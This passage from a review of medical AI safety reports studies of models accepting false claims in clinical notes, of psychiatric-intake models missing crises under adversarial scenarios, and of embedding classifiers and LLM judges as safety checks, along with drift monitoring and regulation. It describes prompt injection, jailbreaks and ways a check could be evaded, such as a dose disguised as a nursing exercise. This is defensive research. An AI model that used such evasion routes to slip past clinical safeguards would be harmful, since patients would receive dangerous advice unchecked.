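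The models accepted about 32 percent of the false claims overall. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that they accepted almost 47 percent of those in discharge notes but only 9 percent of those from Reddit. In one example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 percent of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25 percent.

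The prompt asked the models to look for errors, so a model that was only summarising the note might miss more. An appeal to authority made the models more likely to accept a false claim, but an appeal to the claim's popularity made them less likely to accept it.

The specialist-consensus note in the study by Sakib and colleagues probably works for the same reason as a copied mistake, because the model relies on confident clinical statements. A defence that compares statements with the patient's findings could catch both, but one that checks for signs of an attacker would miss the honest error and perhaps the attack too. The difference between errors and attacks still matters for estimating risk, because an attacker can choose the most harmful claim, word it convincingly and try again if it fails, while many errors do little damage or contradict something else in the record. The 47 percent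 figure is therefore not an attack success rate, and an attacker could well succeed more often.

### A psychiatric interviewer under pressure

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, tested whether training can make a clinical model safer in difficult conversations (*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, October 2026). They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small current model, interview thousands of simulated patients and rewarded it for accurate diagnosis, good communication and safe decisions. They then compared the trained and original versions on 256 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

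Only some of these scenarios involve jailbreaks or prompt injection. In others, a simulated patient hides a crisis behind a physical complaint, invents symptoms, demands an unsafe prescription or refuses care. A patient who conceals suicidal thoughts out of shame isn't attacking the model, but the conversation can go wrong in a similar way.

| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
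| Recommended a treatment unsafe for the patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Failed to send a patient in crisis to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |

Training helped most with unsafe treatments and least with warning signs. The trained model still failed to escalate in 33 of the 256 scenarios (13%), mostly when the patient was hiding the crisis. That figure probably understates how often the model misses a crisis, because the 256 scenarios may include some without one. If half of them involved a crisis, the model would have missed about a quarter of the crises.

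Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's replies can block a dangerous prescription but can't detect when the model has failed to ask a question. They recommend a checklist that the model must complete before it can end an interview, monitoring during the conversation, and review by a clinician. They tested the model without outside safety filters, so a system with those filters might make fewer of the errors that appear in its replies.

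The 256 scenarios used simulated patients and an automated judge from the same family of models that had supplied the training rewards. Separately, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of interviews, and other psychiatrists who rated the transcripts preferred the trained model in 76.7 percent of pairs, so the general improvement was real. But the standardised gain was about three times as large with simulated patients and the automated judge as with psychiatrists in both roles, and the two methods hardly agreed on which scenarios had improved. Psychiatrists did not repeat the 256 safety scenarios, and the study did not compare the model with human interviewers. Even in the interviews with psychiatrists, the trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment only 46.7 percent of the time.

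### From experiments to real patients

None of these studies documents an injury to a real patient, though an entry in an incident register can suggest otherwise. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) classifies the problem as an incident in which AI led directly to harm. Its evidence is an experiment in which attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time and chatbots recommended dangerous drugs for pregnant women. These details match the *JAMA Network Open* simulation, so a count of injuries that included such entries would include simulated patients.

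The experiments also leave out much of what happens between a model's reply and a patient's treatment. A pharmacist might question a prescription for thalidomide, and a radiologist would normally look at the scan. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation had no clinician oversight. But a patient using a chatbot at home may have nobody to check its advice, and a busy clinician may trust a fluent summary. Most of the studies also put the malicious text straight into the model's input, so they measure its effect once it is there, not how often an attacker would succeed in getting it there.

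The lack of injuries in these studies is weak evidence that attacks on deployed systems are rare, because a manipulated recommendation can look exactly like an ordinary model error. A patient whose tumour went unreported might never learn why. To distinguish manipulation from error, a hospital would have to keep the exact text and images the model received, including any words its staff never saw.

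## Embedding checks in clinical assistants

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined embedding checks built for medical assistants. Broyde and Joshi tested whether a small encoder can enforce a clinic's rules. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, tested whether an embedding shows how urgently a patient needs help. Both teams built contrastive pairs matched by topic, and neither tested its check against an attacker.

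### Matched pairs of medical requests

Broyde and Joshi started with 1,800 harmful requests from MedSafetyBench, a public benchmark. A Gemini model paraphrased each one and wrote a legitimate request about the same condition. Requests in both groups average about 124 characters, so length does not distinguish the groups.

They also made a harder set of 1,743 pairs in which neither text could contain telltale words: negations such as "not" and "without", signs of bad intent such as "fake" and "bypass", and reassuring words such as "safely" and "ethically". In one pair, the violation asks how hospital staff can view a patient's history outside the standard access rules, while the permitted request asks how they can view it under the emergency access rules.

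The table shows the percentage of violations that logistic regression caught at a 5 percent false positive rate, using either word counts or the embeddings of a frozen encoder.

| Input to the check | Ordinary pairs | Telltale words banned |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43.39 | 27.88 |
| MiniLM | 55.72 | 33.68 |
| BGE-Large | 78.67 | 52.50 |
| Google's text-embedding-004 | 92.61 | 72.46 |

Without the telltale words, BGE-Large missed almost half of the violations. Some verbal clues probably remained, because word counts alone still gave an AUC of 0.76.

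The LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also had more trouble with the harder set. It caught 93.3 percent of violations in the ordinary pairs and wrongly flagged 6.0 percent of permitted requests. On the harder pairs it wrongly flagged only 2.7 percent, but it caught only about 82 percent of violations, a figure inferred from its 89.5 percent accuracy. Banning the words may have made some requests ambiguous for any reader, and clinicians did not review all the labels.

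Fine-tuning on the ordinary pairs raised BGE-Large's AUC from 0.953 to 0.979. Broyde and Joshi report no fine-tuned result for the harder pairs, so it is unclear whether the encoder got better at assessing the requests themselves or only at using the telltale words.

Privacy violations were much easier to detect. In each of another 832 pairs, one text contained identifiers such as a patient's name and the date of a visit. Word counts classified 99.7 percent of these texts correctly, and frozen BGE-Large and the judge each classified 99.6 percent correctly. A set of handwritten patterns took 0.05 milliseconds per text, missed about 24 violations and wrongly flagged one permitted text. Names, dates and record numbers have a recognisable form, so detecting them requires little understanding of the request.

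### Enforcing four rules at once

A real assistant has to follow several rules at once, so Broyde and Joshi invented a company, Generic HealthCorp, whose assistant must not reveal identifiers, diagnose or prescribe, write above a ten-year-old's reading level, or criticise the company. They generated 500 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text obeys all four rules and the other breaks exactly one.

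The published examples are possible assistant replies, not patient messages, so the test mainly covers checks on a model's output. In one pair, the prohibited reply attributes a rash to an allergy and tells the patient to buy hydrocortisone cream. The permitted reply suggests gentle soap and explains that an assistant can't diagnose.

Fine-tuning raised BGE-Large's accuracy on this set from 86.8 to 98.9 percent. The judge's accuracy was 99.2 percent, a difference of three texts in 1,000 that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the percentage of violations of each rule that the checks caught.

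| Check | Identifiers | Diagnosis or prescription | Reading level | Company image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 100 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 100 |
| BGE-Large, fine-tuned | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| MiniLM, fine-tuned | 100 | 92.0 | 85.3 | 98.0 |
| text-embedding-004, frozen | 100 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 98.0 |

The fine-tuned BGE-Large caught 148 of the 150 texts that diagnosed or prescribed, which is the most relevant result for the diabetes clinic. Most of its misses concerned reading level, a matter of style. The overall accuracy does not measure medical safety, because 300 of the 500 violations broke the rules on reading level or the company's image.

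The comparison also favours the encoder. Its training texts came from the same generator and covered the same 50 scenarios as the test texts, while the judge received no training examples. Broyde and Joshi tested only the frozen encoder on unfamiliar scenarios. Its average accuracy was still 87.0 percent, but in the worst scenario it classified only 12 of 20 texts correctly.

### Why a single threshold lowered recall

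Broyde and Joshi then used the results on these 1,000 texts to simulate their cascade, with the fine-tuned encoder as the first check. They began with a single threshold, sending texts that scored above 0.5 to the judge.

The cascade misses the nine violations that the encoder misses, because the judge never receives them. The judge receives the other 491 but wrongly releases seven. The cascade therefore misses 16 violations, more than either check misses alone.

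| Routing | Violations missed, of 500 | Permitted texts sent to judge | Violations sent to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 9 | – | – |
| Judge alone | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| One threshold, 0.50 | 16 | 0.4% | 98.2% |
| One threshold, 0.05 | 8 | 3.6% | 99.8% |
| Two thresholds, 0.20 and 0.80 | 3 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Two thresholds, 0.10 and 0.90 | 3 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Two thresholds, 0.05 and 0.95 | 6 | 3.6% | 8.8% |

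Six of the judge's seven misses scored at least 0.917, so an upper threshold of 0.80 or 0.90 lets the encoder block them before they reach the judge. Raising the threshold to 0.95 sends several of them to the judge, which releases them.

Broyde and Joshi also object that a single threshold sends about half of all texts to the judge, but this happens only because half of their texts are violations. If one text in 1,000 broke a rule, a single threshold of 0.50 would send about 0.5 percent of texts to the judge, and the band from 0.20 to 0.80 would send about 0.6 percent. The advantage of two thresholds is that they miss fewer violations.

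The encoder and the judge never made a mistake on the same text. Earlier comparisons of embedding checks and judges did not count shared misses, so this is more direct evidence that the two fail on different texts. But the two checks made few mistakes. The encoder caught all seven texts that the judge missed, which is compatible with a true catch rate on such texts as low as about 65 percent. Even if their errors were independent, two checks with error rates this low would share no mistakes about 88 percent of the time.

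All these results come from synthetic pairs, and nobody tried to get past the check. A manipulated assistant might state a dose inside a nursing exercise, or give the dose and then add that it can't prescribe, but the study tested neither case. Most of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on small fine-tuned classifiers succeeded, so high accuracy on texts that weren't written to evade the check is weak evidence of robustness.

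### Grading the urgency of patients' searches

Řeháček and colleagues collected 79,658 distinct Czech queries that people had typed into a cancer centre's website. With oncologists, they defined three scales from 0 to 2:

- Medical urgency runs from no urgent physical problem, through a need to contact a doctor, to an emergency that requires an ambulance.
- Psychological urgency runs from no expressed distress, through distress, to suicidal intent.
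- Topic sensitivity runs from practical matters such as appointments, through ordinary questions about illness, to subjects such as prognosis and the end of life.

The first two scales help decide who should respond to a patient, not whether the patient has broken a rule. The despairing patient whose conversation resembled an attack would score high on psychological urgency, so the clinic could offer help instead of a refusal.

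The researchers built a linear probe for each scale. They grouped the queries by topic and had a language model rewrite real queries to be more urgent while keeping the same topic. They then got the probe by embedding both versions and averaging the differences, which removes much of the shared topic.

They used much larger encoders than Broyde and Joshi did, including open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. Most of these encoders accept an instruction about what the embedding should represent, which can greatly change the results. With Google's gemini-embedding-2, agreement with the oncologists on medical urgency rose from 0.21 without an instruction to 0.65 with one that described the scale. But a generic instruction lowered another encoder's agreement on psychological urgency from 0.62 to 0.09.

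These agreement figures are quadratic-weighted kappas. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the grades that two graders give query i, then

κ = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / D

where D is the value of the same sum that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Squaring makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one.

Kappa doesn't measure how many emergencies a check misses. If an oncologist and a probe each grade 100 queries, and each gives 60 zeros, 30 ones and 10 twos, D is 90. If they differ by one grade on 24 queries, kappa is 1 − 24/90, or 0.73. Kappa is also 0.73 if they differ on only six queries, where the probe gave three emergencies a 0 and three harmless queries a 2.

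Two oncologists independently graded 200 queries, of which 90 were real and 110 synthetic. The table shows agreement on the real ones.

| Comparison | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency |
|---|---|---|
| One oncologist with the other | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Best probe with the oncologists | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with the oncologists | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b with the oncologists | 0.72 | 0.89 |
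| GPT-5.4 with the oncologists | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The probes did about as well as the smaller of the two open language models and could process about 30 times as many queries in the same time. But Řeháček and colleagues picked the best of 13 combinations of encoder and instruction using these same 90 queries, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. They acknowledge this, and also that the sample is too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.18 between a probe and a language model.

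The 0.81 for psychological urgency is little evidence of how well the probe detects suicidal intent. A language model labelled only two real queries in the search logs as expressing such intent, and about 97 percent of the evaluation examples at that grade were synthetic. On real queries, the figure mostly measures how well the probe separates calm from distressed patients.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

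To measure missed emergencies directly, Řeháček and colleagues took 28 real queries that GPT-5.4 had labelled as clear medical emergencies. The probe gave 24 a 2 and the other four a 1, so it would have prompted some action for all 28. The language model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed eight, giving them a 0, and missed 12 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

However, the probe escalated 26 of 133 harmless queries, or 19.5 percent, while the language model escalated none. The two systems therefore balanced missed emergencies and false alarms differently, and a language model told to escalate more readily might also have missed fewer emergencies. The probe's zero misses in 28 emergencies are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11 percent.

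The probe's practical advantage is its continuous score, which lets a hospital move the threshold. The language model produces only a grade, so a hospital must rewrite the prompt and test it again to make the model more or less cautious.

### A probe that learned the topic

The probe for topic sensitivity had the lowest agreement with the oncologists, at 0.49. Topic alone accounted for 81 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 12 percent in the medical urgency scores and 22 percent in the psychological urgency scores.

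The training pairs cause this. A question about parking can't become a question about dying without changing its topic, so the researchers could not match pairs on the sensitivity scale. For 82 percent of the most sensitive examples, they instead subtracted the average of all the least sensitive queries, which were administrative. The resulting direction mainly separates clinical questions from administrative ones.

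The urgency probes responded to more than the topic of a query. In pairs of queries on the same topic, changing the medical urgency moved the score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing did. For psychological urgency, the ratio was 6.2.

However, nobody tested whether a person could deliberately mislead the probes. The people who typed these queries wanted information and had little reason to disguise their symptoms. A patient who feared being admitted to hospital might describe an emergency in milder words. Scores on the scale also depend only on what is written in the query, so one that mentions only diarrhoea gets a 0 even if immunotherapy could have caused dangerous bowel inflammation.

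### Unprofessional messages and changed diagnoses

Two other studies use encoders on clinical text but measure different things. On a platform called 2-Sigma, medical students practise interviewing patients simulated by a language model. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, built a detector for messages that derail these interviews. They call such messages jailbreaks, a term that here includes rude, joking or irrelevant remarks.

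Six people rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction. Fine-tuned encoders predicted the four ratings, and a second classifier used only these predictions to determine whether to raise an alarm. An instructor can therefore see which rating caused it.

On 281 messages from unseen conversations, the most accurate version caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 other messages. Better encoders would prevent only some of these errors, since the same kind of classifier still missed six jailbreaks when it used people's ratings. Some of the missed messages politely asked for the answer that the student was supposed to work out. They were professional and medically relevant, as the disguised nursing exercise would be. The detector measures whether a message suits a clinical interview, which doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer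 would be dangerous.

*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) proposes the flip rate, which is the share of clinical notes whose predicted diagnosis changes after the note is edited. An encoder embeds each note, and a simple classifier predicts a diagnosis from the embedding. The edits hide symptoms, negate them, replace terms with synonyms or alter numbers by 5 to 15 percent.

The published figures don't fit this definition of the flip rate. It must be 0 when nothing is edited, but the tables give 0.91, and the figure falls as the edits increase. The tables appear to show how often the classifier agrees with a language model's diagnosis. If so, replacing all the identified medical terms with synonyms lowered agreement from 0.91 to 0.73. Hiding the terms lowered it to 0.35, but removing or negating a symptom such as chest pain can rightly change a diagnosis.

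The definition is still useful for testing a safety check. A clinic could replace terms in its test messages with exact synonyms and count how often the check's decision changes. Each change would mean one of the two decisions was wrong. This would measure accidental instability but not resistance to an attacker, who would search for a synonym that gets past the check.

### Choosing a check for each rule

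In the diabetes clinic, an embedding check is most suitable for enforcing rules whose violations have a recognisable form and can be judged from the text alone.

| Rule or risk | First check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in text that leaves the clinic | Patterns and a small classifier | The system removes the identifiers and continues |
| A dose, diagnosis or prescription in a reply | Fine-tuned encoder, plus a pattern for quantities | A judge reads uncertain cases, and the patient gets a referral if the reply breaks the rule |
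| A possible emergency or suicidal intent | Urgency probes on the patient's message | The patient sees emergency contacts at once, and staff are alerted |
| A request whose purpose or history matters | LLM judge with the whole conversation | The assistant answers without a dose or refers the patient |
| Advice that depends on the medical record | Clinician | The clinician decides |

A patient's own name or date of birth should not lead to a refusal, because the patient has done nothing wrong by giving it. Removing it protects privacy with almost no disadvantage to the patient. The limit on doses is harder to enforce because a reply can imply a quantity without stating one, for example by telling the patient to take twice the leaflet's recommended starting dose.

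The order of the checks also matters. A patient might write, "I took my metformin twice by mistake and feel sick. How much is safe?" A check for dose requests could wrongly block this message because it resembles a violation, and the patient would get a standard refusal when they may need urgent help. The clinic should therefore check for urgency first and let a possible emergency override the refusal.

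The threshold for urgency depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a message describes an emergency, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of an unnecessary review. Escalating is worthwhile when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (M + F)

If the clinic considers one missed emergency as bad as 1,000 unnecessary reviews, it should escalate any message with more than about a 0.1 percent probability of being an emergency. The probability has to be accurate for the clinic's own messages, where emergencies are much rarer than in most test sets.

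That policy may exceed the clinic's capacity. If the CG-Probes rate of 19.5 percent applied to 1,000 harmless messages a day, staff would do 195 unnecessary reviews. At three minutes each, these would take almost ten hours, and a real emergency might wait in the queue. The clinic could reduce F by showing emergency advice automatically for a grade of 1 and alerting staff only for a grade of 2. But the probe gave four of the 28 emergencies a grade of 1, so those patients would get only the automatic advice.

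Wrongful blocks are less visible because the affected patients may leave. Some might ask a general chatbot that doesn't follow the clinic's rules, and others might put off seeking help. The clinic can limit this harm by giving every blocked patient a phone number and a way to reach a person.

Some protection against a persistent attacker has to come from outside the check. Goh and colleagues recommend that health systems verify each user's identity and limit how often the user can send requests. An attacker who can try only a few rewordings an hour has less chance of finding one that works. In their framework, suppliers build the controls, the hospital's security staff monitor them, and a clinical committee decides what the assistant may do. They note that the framework still needs testing in real health systems.

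### Monitoring for drift

A check can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Patients may start asking about a new drug, or a new version of the assistant may word its replies differently. A cloud provider may also replace the encoder, after which the clinic would have to recompute its anchors and thresholds.

The clinic should keep a fixed set of labelled texts and run it again after every change to the encoder, the assistant or the rules. Because the texts are fixed, any change in the results comes from the system. If the results stay the same but live messages trigger more alarms, the messages have probably changed.

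The daily number of alarms gives an early warning. If the check normally flags 5 percent of 1,000 daily messages, the count should stay between about 29 and 71 almost every day, assuming the messages are independent. One patient who rewords a blocked request 15 times might not push the total outside this range, so the clinic should also count blocks per user. Goh and colleagues want hospitals to log every blocked request and set alerts for suspicious patterns of use.

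Clinicians have to read a random sample of allowed conversations to find violations that the check missed, because these raise no alarm. If they find no violations in 300 conversations, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent, which could still mean ten a day among 1,000 conversations. Reading extra conversations that scored just below the threshold would find more missed violations for the same effort, but staff should count these separately because they aren't typical of allowed conversations.

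New attacks also require new tests. In *The PIEE Cycle*, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for attacking a model that clinicians can carry out without AI expertise and repeat as models and guidelines change. They include attacks that exploit the hospital hierarchy by impersonating a senior doctor. The procedure is still a proposal, and they warn that it could take a lot of staff time.

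### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

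According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the FDA proposes to hold devices to a higher standard the more autonomous or clinically important they are. Manufacturers would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its competence clinically, an approach modelled on how doctors are trained. They might also have to monitor the underlying language model, even if another company supplies it.

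*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments in a comment period that closed on 19 October. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A clinic's information assistant may therefore reach patients without FDA review of its safety checks.

Two earlier FDA documents cover AI devices more generally. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft, makes nonbinding recommendations that include sections on cybersecurity and performance monitoring. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on how a manufacturer can describe future changes so that the agency reviews them together with the device. Such a plan might cover retraining an encoder on new attacks, but an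 urgent repair of a kind the manufacturer hadn't foreseen might still need a separate review.

The European Union's AI Act deals with attacks more directly. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. The Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a system that grades urgency might fall under these rules even if an assistant that only explains medicines does not.

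These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will translate the law into working procedures.

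Medical devices may also get different treatment. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has similar AI rules. A clinic that buys an assistant before these dates can't rely on the Act to make the supplier test it against attackers, so the clinic would have to require this testing in the contract.
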